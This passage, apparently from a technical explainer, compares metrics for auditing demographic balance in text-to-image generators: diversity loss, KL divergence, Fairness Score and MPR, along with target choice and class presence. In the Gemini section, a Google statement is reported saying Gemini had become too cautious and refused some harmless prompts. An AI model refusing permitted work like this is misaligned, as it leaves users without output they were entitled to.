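KL(actual‖target) averages log(p_i / t_i) over the images that the generator makes, where p_i is the actual frequency of class i and t_i is its target frequency. A class that the generator never produces adds zero to this average, so the divergence stays finite unless the generator produces a class whose target is zero. KL(target‖actual) averages log(t_i / p_i) and weights each class by its target frequency. If the generator never produces a class with a nonzero target, p_i is zero in the denominator and the divergence becomes infinite.

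Y scores better in both directions. KL(actual‖target) is nearly tied, at 0.026 for X and 0.023 for Y, but KL(target‖actual) is 0.043 for X and 0.022 for Y. KL(target‖actual) is better at detecting a disappearing group because it grows without limit as a class's actual frequency approaches zero. Unlike Δ, it also takes the other classes into account. But it is infinite when a class is missing, so if an auditor scores 100 occupations and one of them lacks a class, the average over all 100 is infinite.

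*Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (Teo and Cheung, 2021) left KL divergence out of its comparison of scores for this reason and because the two directions of KL give different values. KL divergence does separate the two ten-class distributions that total variation distance can't. KL(actual‖target) is 1.08 for the one with a 60% class and 0.69 for the other.

### Fairness discrepancy and the Fairness Score

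Choi, Grover and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Generative Modeling via Weak Supervision*, trained GANs on a large, skewed set of celebrity photographs together with a smaller set that had the desired proportions. To see whether this made the output more balanced, they introduced the fairness discrepancy, which is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of frequencies:

fairness discrepancy = √( Σ (p_i − t_i)² )

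The frequencies are averages of the classifier's probabilities rather than counts of its labels, so a portrait rated 60% likely to show a woman adds 0.6 to the women and 0.4 to the men. The discrepancy is 0.065 for X and 0.119 for Y. Squaring the gaps gives large ones extra weight, since one gap of ten points adds as much to the sum as a hundred gaps of one point. The gaps are measured in percentage points rather than relative to each class's target, so losing four points from class 4 counts no more than losing four from class 1.

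Teo and Cheung pointed out that the maximum of this score depends on the number of classes. With an equal-share target, the maximum, reached when every image falls in one class, is 0.707 for two classes and 0.866 for four. They proposed dividing each score by its maximum so that results always range from 0 to 1. A generator that produces 90% women and 10% men against an even target then scores 0.8 instead of 0.57.

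They also tested how much labelling errors distort the scores. They drew real photographs in known proportions, labelled them with a classifier, and compared each measured score with the score for the true proportions. With 16 classes, the average error was 0.116 for absolute differences and 0.176 for squared ones. Absolute differences also had the smaller error when every photograph came from one class. Squared differences had the smaller error when all classes were equally common (0.059 against 0.085, averaged over different numbers of classes). Auditors usually worry about badly skewed generators, and absolute differences are the safer choice for those.

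The Fairness Score applies the same rescaling to absolute differences and then flips the result so that higher is better. Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, used it to test a method for making Stable Diffusion's output more balanced, and it is the balance score that Onoda and colleagues calculated with three labellers. For D classes, it is

F = 1 − Σ |p_i − 1/D| / (2(1 − 1/D))

The target for each of the D classes is always an equal share, 1/D. The sum is twice the total variation distance (TV) from equal shares, and the largest value TV can take is 1 − 1/D, so F = 1 − TV / (1 − 1/D). F is 1 when all classes are equally common and 0 when all images fall in one class.

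Unlike the other scores in the example, the Fairness Score always measures closeness to equal shares, not to the 70-15-10-5 target. X scores 0.33 and Y scores 0.53, but a generator that matched the target exactly would score only 0.40. Y beats it because Y's errors move its output towards equal shares. To score X and Y against the original target on a similar scale, an auditor could divide total variation distance by its largest possible value for that target, 0.95, and subtract the result from 1. X would then score higher than Y, with 0.95 against 0.89.

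A Fairness Score can be high even when a class is missing. If one of D classes is missing and the others are equally common, F is 1 − 1/(D − 1), which is 0.75 for five classes and 0.89 for ten. Only a score above that level guarantees that every class is present. After Onoda and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to show more groups, its score for five races was 0.77 with FairFace's labels, just above the 0.75 threshold. With labels from CLIP and Qwen2.5-VL it was 0.66 and 0.64, so those two scores alone can't rule out a missing race.

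### Choosing a score

The table gives the results for X and Y. The last column shows the results for X if it loses class 4 and that class's remaining 1% goes to class 1.

| Score | X | Y | X without class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity loss (Δ) | 0.80 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Total variation distance | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| KL(actual‖target) | 0.026 | 0.023 | 0.053 |
| KL(target‖actual) | 0.043 | 0.022 | infinite |
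| Fairness discrepancy | 0.065 | 0.119 | 0.079 |
| Fairness Score (equal shares; higher is better) | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.32 |

Even without class 4, X scores better than Y on total variation distance and fairness discrepancy. That ranking is right for someone who wants 1,000 synthetic portraits that resemble a population overall, because they would have fewer to replace with X. Total variation distance suits that purpose and is the easiest score to explain. If the concern is that a minority might disappear, Δ is the better choice, because no improvement for the majority can offset the loss. KL(target‖actual) is a compromise when no class is missing, although a value such as 0.043 means little to most readers. The Fairness Score makes sense only if the goal is equal shares.

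In practice, the scores often agree because many generators make the same error of showing too many White people. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) used KL divergence and total variation distance to compare Stable Diffusion 2.1's portraits of six occupations with a target of equal shares for six races. They rescaled both scores so that higher values meant more diversity. When a person had checked the labels, the occupations ranked in the same order on both scores, from cashiers (the most diverse) to software developers (the least).

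Two measures can rank results in the same order but differ on which ones pass a threshold. Yamani and Baslyman required a diversity score of at least 0.70. With the classifier's own labels, the portraits of bakers passed by KL divergence, at 0.71, but failed by total variation distance, at 0.67.

Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* and found that most studies measure a disparity, or the distance to a target, without stating how large a gap is acceptable. They argue for explicit limits and describe one audit that checked whether occupations fell within 5% of American workforce statistics.

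Choosing a limit takes as much care as choosing a score, however. If every class had to be within five percentage points of its target, Y would fail because of class 1 and X would pass. X would still pass if it produced no images of class 4, provided none of the lost images went to class 1, which is already at its limit. A limit on the relative shortfall, such as Δ below 0.2, protects small groups much better.

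### Joint classes

All these scores can miss a loss that appears only when two attributes are combined. Suppose half the portraits should show women, 80% should show people of ethnicity A and 20% ethnicity B, with women and men equally common in each. A generator produces the following 100 portraits, with targets in brackets:

| | Women | Men | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity A | 50 (40) | 30 (40) | 80 (80) |
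| Ethnicity B | 0 (10) | 20 (10) | 20 (20) |
| Total | 50 (50) | 50 (50) | 100 |

The generator never shows a woman of ethnicity B, but separate audits of gender and ethnicity find no gap. Only an audit of the four joint classes detects the missing class, with a Δ of 1 and a total variation distance of 0.20.

Real datasets can have the same kind of imbalance. Choi and colleagues built a deliberately skewed training set that was half women and half men, but black-haired women made up only 6.3% of the images and other women 43.7%. They therefore calculated the fairness discrepancy over all four combinations of gender and hair colour. Their classifier was about 98% accurate for gender alone but only about 88% accurate for the four combinations.

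Splitting classes into smaller ones can raise Δ and total variation distance but never lower them. The ratio p_i / t_i for a broad class is an average of the ratios for its parts, so at least one part is as far off target as the whole, or further. A low Δ for broad classes therefore doesn't show that the smaller groups within them are close to their targets.

The Fairness Score doesn't behave this way, because its divisor also depends on the number of classes. The starting model that Onoda and colleagues used scored 0.494 for five races and 0.530 for the ten combinations of race and gender, based on FairFace's labels. The higher score suggests better balance, although the total variation distance from equal shares, calculated from these scores, is slightly larger for the ten combinations (about 0.42, compared with 0.40 for the five races). The score is higher only because the largest possible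 distance is 0.9 for ten classes and 0.8 for five. Scores for different numbers of classes are therefore not directly comparable, even though they share a scale from 0 to 1.

### Checking many overlapping groups

The number of joint classes grows quickly as attributes are added. Two genders, two age groups and seven races make 28 combinations. *Multi-Group Proportional Representation for Text-to-Image Models* (Jung, Oesterling and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which 27 attributes produce more than 7 billion, and no audit could generate enough images to measure them all. Multi-group proportional representation (MPR), a metric first developed for search results, instead measures the largest gap between actual and target frequencies among groups defined by only a few attributes.

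MPR compares the generated images with a reference set that has the desired proportions. A function c gives every image a number based on its labels. For each function in a chosen family, the auditor averages these numbers over the generated images and over the reference images, and MPR is the largest difference:

MPR = max over c of | average of c (generated) − average of c (reference) |

Jung and colleagues mostly use decision trees as the functions. A tree of depth 2 checks two yes-or-no labels, such as "woman" and "ethnicity B", and returns +1 or −1. The largest difference comes from a tree that returns +1 for every over-represented combination and −1 for every under-represented one. In the example above, this tree returns +1 for women of ethnicity A and men of ethnicity B, and −1 for the rest. Its average is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 for the generator and 0.50 − 0.50 = 0 for the target, so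 MPR is 0.40. With trees of depth 1, which check only one label, MPR would be 0.

The result of 0.40 is twice the total variation distance over the four joint classes. Jung and colleagues prove that, in general, MPR with trees of depth k is twice the largest total variation distance over all sets of k attributes. An auditor can therefore check every pair or trio of attributes without measuring every combination of all the attributes.

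The winning tree also shows which labels produce the largest gap. Jung and colleagues generated 1,000 portraits for each of several descriptions and compared them with a reference set of real photographs balanced by gender, age and race. For "attractive" people drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1, MPR was 0.66 with one label ("White") and 0.71 with three. For "terrorist", it rose from 0.48 with one label ("Middle Eastern") to 0.79 when the tree could also use "male" and "Indian". Auditing one label at a time would have found most of the imbalance for "attractive" but much less of it for "terrorist".

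The same approach exposed a weakness in methods designed to balance gender alone. Across a group of professions, one such method, FairDiffusion, reduced average MPR from 1.18 to 0.27 when MPR covered only gender, but only from 1.89 to 1.32 when it also covered age and race. Jung and colleagues then trained a model directly to lower MPR and reached 0.08 for gender and 0.25 for all three attributes. Their method had an advantage because they trained it on the measure used for the comparison, but this doesn't affect the poor results of the gender-only methods.

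When MPR uses trees of depth 2, it can't detect a loss that appears only in combinations of three labels, and deeper trees need more images for a reliable estimate. Like total variation distance, MPR with trees also responds weakly to losses in small groups. If a joint class that should make up 1% of the images vanishes, MPR rises by at most 0.02 on a scale that can reach 2. Searching for the worst set of attributes can therefore miss the worst-served group. Δ calculated over joint classes finds that group, but it needs enough images to tell a missing class from one that failed to appear by chance.

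## Which target frequencies should a generator be compared with?

Suppose a generator shows women in 30% of its portraits for an occupation. Women hold 40% of the jobs in that occupation but appear in 20% of the matching training images. Diversity loss (Δ, one minus the smallest ratio of actual to target frequency) depends heavily on whether the auditor uses women's share of jobs or their share of training images as the target.

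| Target | Target share of women | Women, actual ÷ target | Men, actual ÷ target | Δ | Class that falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50% | 0.60 | 1.40 | 0.40 | Women |
| Workforce | 40% | 0.75 | 1.17 | 0.25 | Women |
| Training data | 20% | 1.50 | 0.875 | 0.125 | Men |

Compared with the training data, the generator has made women more common, and men are now underrepresented. The score alone doesn't show this, so an audit should state its target and name the most underrepresented class. Total variation distance is even less informative here, because it is 0.10 for both the workforce and the training data, although the errors are in opposite directions.

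The same kind of reversal occurs in real audits. *Newer Is Not Fairer* compared four versions of Stable Diffusion with an even split and with American labour statistics. The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, showed women in 55% of its portraits of social workers. Against an even split, Δ is 0.10 and men are slightly underrepresented. But women make up 82% of American social workers, and against that figure Δ is 0.33 and women are underrepresented.

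### Equal shares

An equal-share target requires no outside data, which is probably one reason it is so common. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) compared outputs against a target of equal numbers of women and men. For CEOs, two models generated only men and a third generated 98% men, while OpenAI's DALL-E 3 generated 78% women. DALL-E 3's Δ against an even split is 0.56, because men fall short of their 50% target.

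Equal shares are easy to defend for a prompt such as "a person", which gives no reason to favour any group. They also avoid copying past exclusion into new pictures. Their main weakness is that they change with the list of classes. Equal shares over FairFace's seven classes would give East Asian, Southeast Asian and Indian people a combined 43% of the portraits. On the five-class list that Mucher and colleagues used, the single Asian class would get 20%.

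Some developers move towards equal shares without adopting them as a target. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) measured Shannon entropy, scaled from 0 when all images fall in one class to 1 when all classes are equally common. For prompts describing one person, the share of women rose from 14% with DALL-E 3 to 21% with the newer generator, and entropy for gender rose from 0.17 to 0.27. OpenAI writes that there is no single correct balance, but it names higher entropy as a goal, and entropy is highest when the split is even. Its more recent *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 and *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) contain no figures on demographic representation.

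### Training data

A comparison with the training data isolates the model's own effect. In the example above, the training images already underrepresented women relative to the workforce, and the model partly corrected this. A developer who knows that can work on the data instead of the model. But the comparison can't show whether the data were acceptable. For example, a generator that perfectly copied a dataset with 20% women would have a Δ of 0.

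For a face generator that takes no prompt, the auditor only has to label the training images, but for a text-to-image model, the auditor must also decide which of perhaps billions of captioned images count as training data for the prompt "an engineer". *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) showed that the comparison depends heavily on that decision.

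"The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation" compares the gender split in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with the split in its public training data, LAION. For each of 62 occupations, the paper uses 500 generated images from each of four prompts and 500 training images whose captions mention the occupation. On average, the generated images were 12.57 percentage points further from an even split than the training images, so the model seemed to exaggerate the skew in its data considerably.

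However, the captions differed from the prompts, which never mentioned gender. More than half of the captions (59.5%) mentioned the person's gender, and they did so more often when that gender was unusual for the job. For example, 68% of female mechanics had their gender mentioned, compared with 30% of male mechanics. When the researchers removed the captions with gender words and chose those closest in wording to the prompts, the difference fell to 4.35 points.

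Women made up 10% of the engineers that the model generated. They made up 25% of the engineers in all the training images, but only 10% in the images whose captions didn't state a gender. Δ is 0.60 if the target is 25% and 0 if the target is 10%.

Wording can also change who an image is meant to show. Many training captions with the word "president" referred to the head of a company or association, while the model usually drew a head of state. A count of all the "presidents" in LAION is therefore a poor target for the prompt "a photo of the face of a president".

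*How I Met Your Bias* (2025) measured only how the gender skew in Stable Diffusion's images of lawyers changed with the generation settings, so it didn't need to estimate a baseline from LAION. Outsiders usually can't compare a commercial generator's images with its training data. OpenAI, for instance, describes the training data of Images 2.5 only as material from the public internet, from partners, and from users, trainers and researchers.

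### Workforce and population statistics

Official statistics are public and independent of the developer. For each occupation, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) subtracted the share of women in generated images from their share in the American workforce. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared five generators with figures from the German Federal Employment Agency. They also collected human ratings, which agreed only partly with the usual bias scores.

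A workforce target has some public support. The American survey experiment *Users prefer generative AI to reflect real over idealized gender proportions* found the preference stated in its title. But even an accurate picture of a profession can reinforce a stereotype. Mucher and colleagues give the example of American lawyers, of whom 5% are Black, and ask whether a generator should reflect that figure or show a more equal future.

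It can also be difficult to match a prompt to an official category. *Newer Is Not Fairer* found that American statistics have no single category for "cleaner". Janitors and building cleaners are about 29% women, while maids and housekeeping cleaners are about 89% women, so the study used a weighted average of 46%. The highest share of women that any of the four models showed in portraits of cleaners was 20%. For that model, Δ is 0.31 if the target is 29%, 0.57 if it is 46%, and 0.78 if it is 89%. Similarly, the study used the overall figure of 48% women for "scientist", which combines physicists (about 20%) with psychologists (about 75%).

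A target based on population statistics also depends on which place's population is used. Mucher and colleagues compared their generators with the US census, and point out that Asian people would be much more common in a global target. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, which was furthest from the census in their audit, was closer to a global distribution than the census comparison suggests. A generator could in principle use a different target for each country. OpenAI stated in 2025 that it eventually wanted images from open-ended prompts to be more localised to the user. In *Bias in human images prompt*, a post on Adobe's support forum, an Adobe employee (2024) complained that the company's generator, Firefly, already defaulted to the local ethnicity for a user in Singapore. One forum post is weak evidence, but if a generator does this, the results of an audit run from one country may not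 apply to users elsewhere.

### Targets chosen by the user

Another approach lets the user choose the target. Nizam and Davis (2026), in *Who Defines Fairness?*, built a system in which the user chooses equal shares, American or worldwide statistics, or their own proportions before generating any images. If the user chooses statistics, a language model (GPT-4o in the experiments) looks up the figures and returns them with sources and a confidence score.

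For "doctor", one lookup gave 55.2% White, 19.7% Asian, 5.8% Black and 19.3% other. The system writes a separate prompt for each group and divides the images among the prompts in those proportions. A batch of 50 portraits would include about 28 from the prompt for a White doctor and 3 from the prompt for a Black doctor. The system also saves the declared target so that anyone can compare it with the results.

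Nizam and Davis tested 30 occupations with three kinds of target: equal shares for every group, an average of equal shares and the statistics, and a deliberately extreme target concentrated on a single group. For high-status occupations such as doctor and judge, under 2% of the unmodified portraits showed people with one of the two darkest of the six Fitzpatrick skin types. That share rose to 30% with the equal target and 26% with the averaged one. With an extreme target of 80% Black people, 86% of the portraits showed people with the darkest skin type.

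These results show that the output moves in the requested direction, but not that the portraits had the requested racial shares. The researchers set the occupational targets by race but measured skin tone, and equal shares of several races needn't produce equal shares of light, medium and dark skin.

They also ran two earlier methods, EntiGen and ITI-GEN, which aim for balance by changing the prompt. Both produced so many dark-skinned people that their results were further than the unmodified generator's from equal thirds of light, medium and dark skin. The researchers attribute this to captions mentioning dark skin more often than light skin, which gives the words "dark skin" a stronger effect on the model. This resembles what Seshadri and colleagues found in the captions for female mechanics.

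Some statistics that look relevant to a prompt make poor targets. Nizam and Davis reject arrest records as a target for "a person suspected of a crime" and poverty rates for "someone struggling financially", because such figures reflect policing and other systemic causes. For these prompts, their system defaults to equal shares of the six skin types unless the user sets something else.

A user's target can be objectionable. If the user asks for 100% men and gets them, Δ is 0. Nizam and Davis acknowledge that their method could serve exclusionary preferences, and that the language model may return wrong statistics. *T-DIG* (2026), which describes another system that varies images on request, warns that users could ask for variation by ethnicity or gender to produce stereotypes. A low Δ against a user's own target is evidence that the user can control the generator, but the target still has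 to be justified separately.

### Prompts that rule out some classes

All these targets can be wrong when the prompt already determines who should appear. Google's Gemini made this problem widely known in February 2024. Axios reported in *Google pauses AI image generation after diversity controversies* (2024) that users had received pictures of Black founding fathers and a female pope, and of gay couples when they had asked for straight ones. Critics including Elon Musk accused Google of racism or of being "woke". On 22 February, about three weeks after launching the feature, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

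The next day a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people because its users come from all over the world. Someone who asks for football players, for example, probably doesn't want just one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Gemini had also become too cautious over time and refused some harmless prompts.

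Over-diversification means changing the gender or ethnicity of the people shown even though the prompt or its historical context specifies it. A frequency target can account for this by setting the share of every unsuitable class to zero. If the target for "a pope" is 100% men and a generator shows 30% women, Δ is 0.30. Δ is always at least as large as the share of unsuitable images, because those images replace suitable ones. But Δ could also be 0.30 because one suitable class is 30 percentage points too rare, so the score doesn't distinguish too much variety from too little.

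*Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, 2025) introduced DivBench, a benchmark of 60 prompts that separates the two errors. Twenty prompts leave gender and race open ("farmer", "CEO"), 20 imply a gender ("nun", "pope"), and 20 imply a race ("samurai", "Maasai person"). The researchers checked these assignments against sources such as Wikipedia and Wikidata. They then generated 100 images per prompt and used a vision-language model to sort them into two genders and four races (African, East Asian, Indian and Western).

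They then calculated precision and recall. Precision is the share of the classes shown that suit the prompt, so it falls when unsuitable classes appear. Recall is the share of the suitable classes that appear, so it falls when some are missing. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Here are two invented results for race:

| Prompt | Suitable classes | Classes shown | Precision | Recall | F1 |
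|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | All four | Western, East Asian | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Samurai | East Asian | East Asian, Western | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The two F1 scores are the same, but precision and recall show that the farmers have too little variety and the samurai too much.

Friedrich and colleagues tested nine generators. Nearly all had high precision, so over-diversification was uncommon. Recall was much lower for Stable Diffusion, Flux, Imagen and DALL-E, which left out many suitable classes. Adobe's Firefly had the best recall and the best F1 score but showed unsuitable classes more often than the others. A developer whose priority was to avoid another Gemini episode might therefore reject Firefly despite its F1 score.

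The researchers also tried three ways of increasing variety in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Pushing each image towards a random gender and race increased variety, but it also changed people whose gender or race the prompt had fixed. Asking a language model first which attributes the prompt left open worked better. Writing the language model's suggestions into the prompt gave higher precision and recall than any other method they tested, and higher than Firefly's, so variety and suitability didn't conflict in this test.

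DivBench still requires a judgement about targets, because someone has to decide which classes suit each prompt. It treats "President of the United States" as male because no woman has held the office, so an image of a woman as a future president would lower precision. It also assigns a race to "Olympic medal winner", although people from all four of its racial classes have won medals. Its formulas count which classes appear, regardless of frequency, so a set with 97 Western farmers and one farmer from each of the other three classes would have perfect recall.

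OpenAI's 2025 addendum also includes a separate test for unsuitable variety, using prompts such as "the founding fathers", for which it expects no demographic variation. The people shown matched expectations 92% of the time with DALL-E 3 and 97% with the newer generator. Over-diversification can also occur when the prompt doesn't rule out any group. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, Raza, Powers and colleagues (2025) added requests for diversity to prompts about five occupations and found that some generators overcorrected until the output was unrealistically uniform. Evaluators can detect that kind of error with a target frequency for each class, but not with a list of permitted classes.

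### Racial targets in American law

Mucher and colleagues argue that public bodies in the United States would take a legal risk if they required generators to meet racial targets. On their reading, the Supreme Court's 2023 ruling on admissions at Harvard makes it unconstitutional to adjust representation to mirror the surrounding community. A government rule requiring a company's pictures to show people in set proportions could also be compelled speech, because it would force the company to express a message it had not chosen. Such a rule would be lawful only if narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is hard to establish.

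Mucher and colleagues consider measurement legally safer. In 2024 a court objected to a law that made online businesses assess whether their content might harm children. In 2025 another court declined to block a requirement that platforms disclose how their algorithms select content. The researchers think an audit resembles the second case because it reports facts about a generator's output without requiring the company to call that output fair or harmful. A school district could then use the results when choosing software. This is their own reading, and the cases they rely on concerned university admissions and online platforms, so a court might treat image generators differently.

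The argument helps explain why they treat the census as a reference and not as an ideal. They report the total variation distance between each generator's output and census figures, but they don't say what distance would be acceptable. Readers may still easily treat this distance as a quality score, with zero as the best result.

### Conclusions that hold for several targets

People who disagree about the target can still agree on some results. For instance, the two models that drew only men as CEOs have a Δ of 1 against both an even split and the American workforce, where 31% of chief executives are women. All four models in *Newer Is Not Fairer* showed too few women as cleaners whichever official category is the right one, because women made up at most 20% of the cleaners in any model's images and the lowest official figure is 29%.

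If an auditor publishes the class frequencies, readers can calculate Δ for any target and find the range of targets over which one generator scores better than another. For example, if one generator shows 30% women for an occupation and another shows 20%, the first has the lower Δ for every target above about 22% women. Someone who wants 40% and someone who wants 50% would therefore both prefer the first generator. The second scores better only for targets below about 22%, such as the 20% in the training data.

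## When does a class count as present in a set of images?

A user who asks for "a portrait of an engineer" usually gets only a few pictures, and may care more about whether any of them shows a woman than about whether the generator shows women in 20% or 30% of such portraits. Class coverage measures this by counting the classes present in a set of images. But researchers define "present" in several ways, and the definition and the size of the set can affect the count more than a real change in the generator does.

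### Rules for presence

The simplest rule counts a class as present if at least one image in the set shows it, so one image in 10,000 is enough. This rule needs no target frequency. *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026) notes that coverage can therefore reveal a missing category without any numerical comparison, but can't establish what share each category should have.

A stricter rule requires the class to make up a fixed share of the set, such as 5%. Another requires it to reach a fraction of its target frequency, such as half. The three rules each give a different result for this invented set of 50 images.

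| Class | Target | Images out of 50 | At least one image | At least 5% of the set | At least half the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 34 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | 20% | 13 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C | 16% | 2 | Yes | No | No |
| D | 4% | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Classes present | | | 4 | 2 | 3 |

A fixed minimum share is a poor rule for small classes. Class D should have only 4% of the images, so it would usually fail the 5% rule even if the generator matched every target. Chance also affects the result near the threshold. A class with a true frequency of exactly 5% reaches the required three images in only 46% of 50-image sets.

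The half-target rule adjusts for the size of the group, and every class passes it if and only if diversity loss (Δ) is 0.5 or less. In small sets it is often equivalent to the simplest rule. In a set of 50 images, for example, half of class D's target is one image, so a single image is enough.

Researchers can also generate many sets and report the share that contain the class. If 180 of 200 sets include a woman, women are present in 90% of sets. This share describes what a user can expect from one request, but it depends heavily on how many images each set contains.

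### The effect of set size

Suppose a class has frequency q and the generator draws k images independently. Each image fails to show the class with probability 1 − q, so all k fail with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance that at least one image shows the class is therefore

1 − (1 − q)^k

The table applies this formula to a generator that doubles the frequency of a rare class from 1% to 2%.

| Images per set (k) | Sets with the class at q = 1% | Sets with the class at q = 2% | Apparent gain |
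|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 2% | 2.00 times |
| 16 | 14.9% | 27.6% | 1.86 times |
| 50 | 39.5% | 63.6% | 1.61 times |
| 500 | 99.3% | 99.996% | 1.01 times |

The generator improves by the same amount in every row. With 500 images per set, the share of sets containing the class barely rises, because nearly every set contained it already. Reporting the share of sets without the class would make the same result look much larger, since that share falls about 160-fold.

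If P is the share of sets that contain the class and each set has k images, an auditor can recover the class frequency as 1 − (1 − P)^(1/k). For example, if 39.5% of 50-image sets contain the class, the formula gives a frequency of 1%. This works only if the draws are independent and the class has the same frequency in every set.

### Batches of 50 in *Diverse Diffusion*

In *Diverse Diffusion*, Zameshina and colleagues used the share of sets to test a change to Stable Diffusion. The model normally starts each image from unrelated random noise. Their preferred method rejects a new starting noise if it is too close to one already chosen for the same batch, so the batch starts from widely separated points. The method uses no information about ethnicity or gender.

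They generated batches of 50 images from six prompts for photographs of people, with at least 900 batches for each method. They then used DeepFace to classify the faces as men or women and by ethnicity, with four classes: Black, Asian, Hispanic, and White or Middle Eastern. They measured the share of batches with at least three of the four ethnicities. For each combination of ethnicity and gender, they also calculated the share of batches that contained it, and divided the new method's share by ordinary Stable Diffusion's.

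Every combination that originally appeared in under 60% of batches became more common, by up to 2.4 times. Some results for Hispanic people got worse, and Zameshina and colleagues caution that programs don't always identify ethnicity correctly from an image.

The reported gains were largest for the rarest combinations, partly because no combination can appear in more than 100% of batches. One that starts in 60% of batches can have at most a 1.67-fold gain. A 2.4-fold gain is possible only for a combination that starts in about 42% of batches or fewer.

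The gain in presence also differs from the increase in class frequency. If the draws were independent, a rise from 10% to 24% of batches would require the class to become 2.6 times as frequent, and a rise from 40% to 96% would require 6.1 times. But the method chooses each starting noise taking the others into account, so presence can rise without any change in frequency. For example, a class with a frequency of 2% averages one image per batch of 50, but independent draws put it in only 64% of batches, since some batches get two or three such images and others get none. A method that gave every batch exactly one would raise presence to 100%, a gain of 1.57 times, with the class still at 2%. That would help a user who looks at one batch, but it wouldn't make a large collection of images any more balanced.

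The three-of-four rule also has a weakness, because it allows one ethnicity to be missing entirely. If a generator showed the four ethnicities in 85%, 10%, 5% and 0% of its images, and each image were drawn independently, 92% of its 50-image batches would pass.

### Counting several outputs as one

Zameshina and colleagues had already applied the same idea to Δ in *Fairness in Generative Modeling*. They proposed that a program return several images per request and let the user choose. A class then counts as produced if any of the images shows it, and the formula for Δ uses the share of requests that produce the class instead of the class frequency.

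Counting a class as present when at least one image in the set shows it can erase a measured loss without any change to the generator. Suppose a rare class has a target of 10% and a frequency of 2%, and a common class has a target of 90% and a frequency of 98%. With one image per request, Δ is 0.80. With six images per request, 98% of the images still show the common class, but the rare class now appears in 11.4% of requests and the common class in practically all of them. Both exceed their targets, and Δ falls to −0.11. Δ can't normally be negative, but here it is because the shares of requests add up to more than 100%.

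The new score is useful because it measures how often a user who wants the rare class will find it among the options. It doesn't apply to someone who takes the first image or to a company that publishes every image.

Extra images help reliably only when they are drawn independently, and some of the tests by Zameshina and colleagues didn't use independent draws. In one test, the program reconstructed a Black person's face from a heavily pixelated picture and returned nine candidates. At least one candidate had the right ethnicity in 16% to 83% of cases, depending on how the program searched for and selected candidates. For an Asian woman, the range was 0% to 38%.

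In another test, the program returned 16 images chosen by several criteria, including estimated image quality. It selected them from the images that no other image beat on every criterion. In 8 of 12 configurations, Δ was 8% to 19% higher than with a single image, even though any of the 16 could make a class count as present. Simply running the generator several times was safer. Zameshina and colleagues explain that common classes tend to receive higher quality scores, so the selected images can all come from the largest class.

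### Classes that are missing by chance

A class can be missing from a set of images even if the generator produces it at exactly its target rate. At a rate of 2%, the class is absent from 13% of 100-image samples (0.98^100 = 0.13), which gives a Δ of 1. It appears at most once in 40% of samples, which gives a Δ of at least 0.5. With three such classes, at least one is missing from 35% of samples. A Δ of 1 from 100 images is therefore weak evidence that the generator no longer produces a small class.

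To see how common an unseen class might still be, an auditor can look for the frequency at which a complete absence would have only a 5% chance. Solving (1 − q)^n = 0.05 gives approximately

q ≈ 3 / n

If a class appears in none of 100 images, its frequency is probably below 3%, and if it appears in none of 1,000, its frequency is probably below 0.3%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 16 images the exact limit is 17%, so a class missing from such a small set could still be common.

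Larger audits can support stronger conclusions. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestrio (2026) generated 1,600 images each with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5, using four neutral prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". DeepFace labelled none of the Gemini images as Black or Asian and none of the GPT images as Middle Eastern. By the rule of three, each of these labels has a frequency below about 0.2% in that model's images for this mix of prompts.

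The zeros also show that false positives were rare. If DeepFace had wrongly labelled even 1% of the Gemini faces as Black, about 16 such labels should have appeared. It could still have missed some Black people by giving them another label.

In *Statistical attribute alignment for black-box generative AI via output post-processing*, Jiang, Austern and colleagues (2026) looked for 16 joint classes, formed from two genders, two age groups and four races. They asked the open generator HiDream-O1-Image for 1,000 headshots of "a person working in medicine or healthcare". Only 3 of the 16 classes appeared, all of them young women (White, Black and Hispanic). When the prompt told the model to choose a class at random, 5 of the 16 appeared in another 1,000 images, all of them women and none White.

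A third set of 1,000 images used prompts that each named one of the 16 classes. All 16 appeared, and 97.4% of the images matched the class requested. HiDream can therefore draw an older Asian man in medical clothes, although it never did in 1,000 attempts when the prompt didn't specify a class. A generator may still be able to produce a class that is missing from its images for one prompt.

Measuring a class's frequency takes many more images than detecting the class. If a class makes up 2% of a generator's output, 149 images give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, but an auditor needs about 3,000 to estimate its frequency to within half a percentage point.

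Benchmarks that generate only a few images per prompt can still measure an average tendency. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, found a correlation of 0.62 between bias scores from two single seeds (a seed is the number that fixes the starting noise). The average over three seeds had a reliability of 0.83, where 1 would mean no random error, and *IMPLICIT-Bench* recommends using at least three. But three images are far too few to establish whether a class is present, because a class with a frequency of 10% is missing from 73% of three-image sets.

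### False positives

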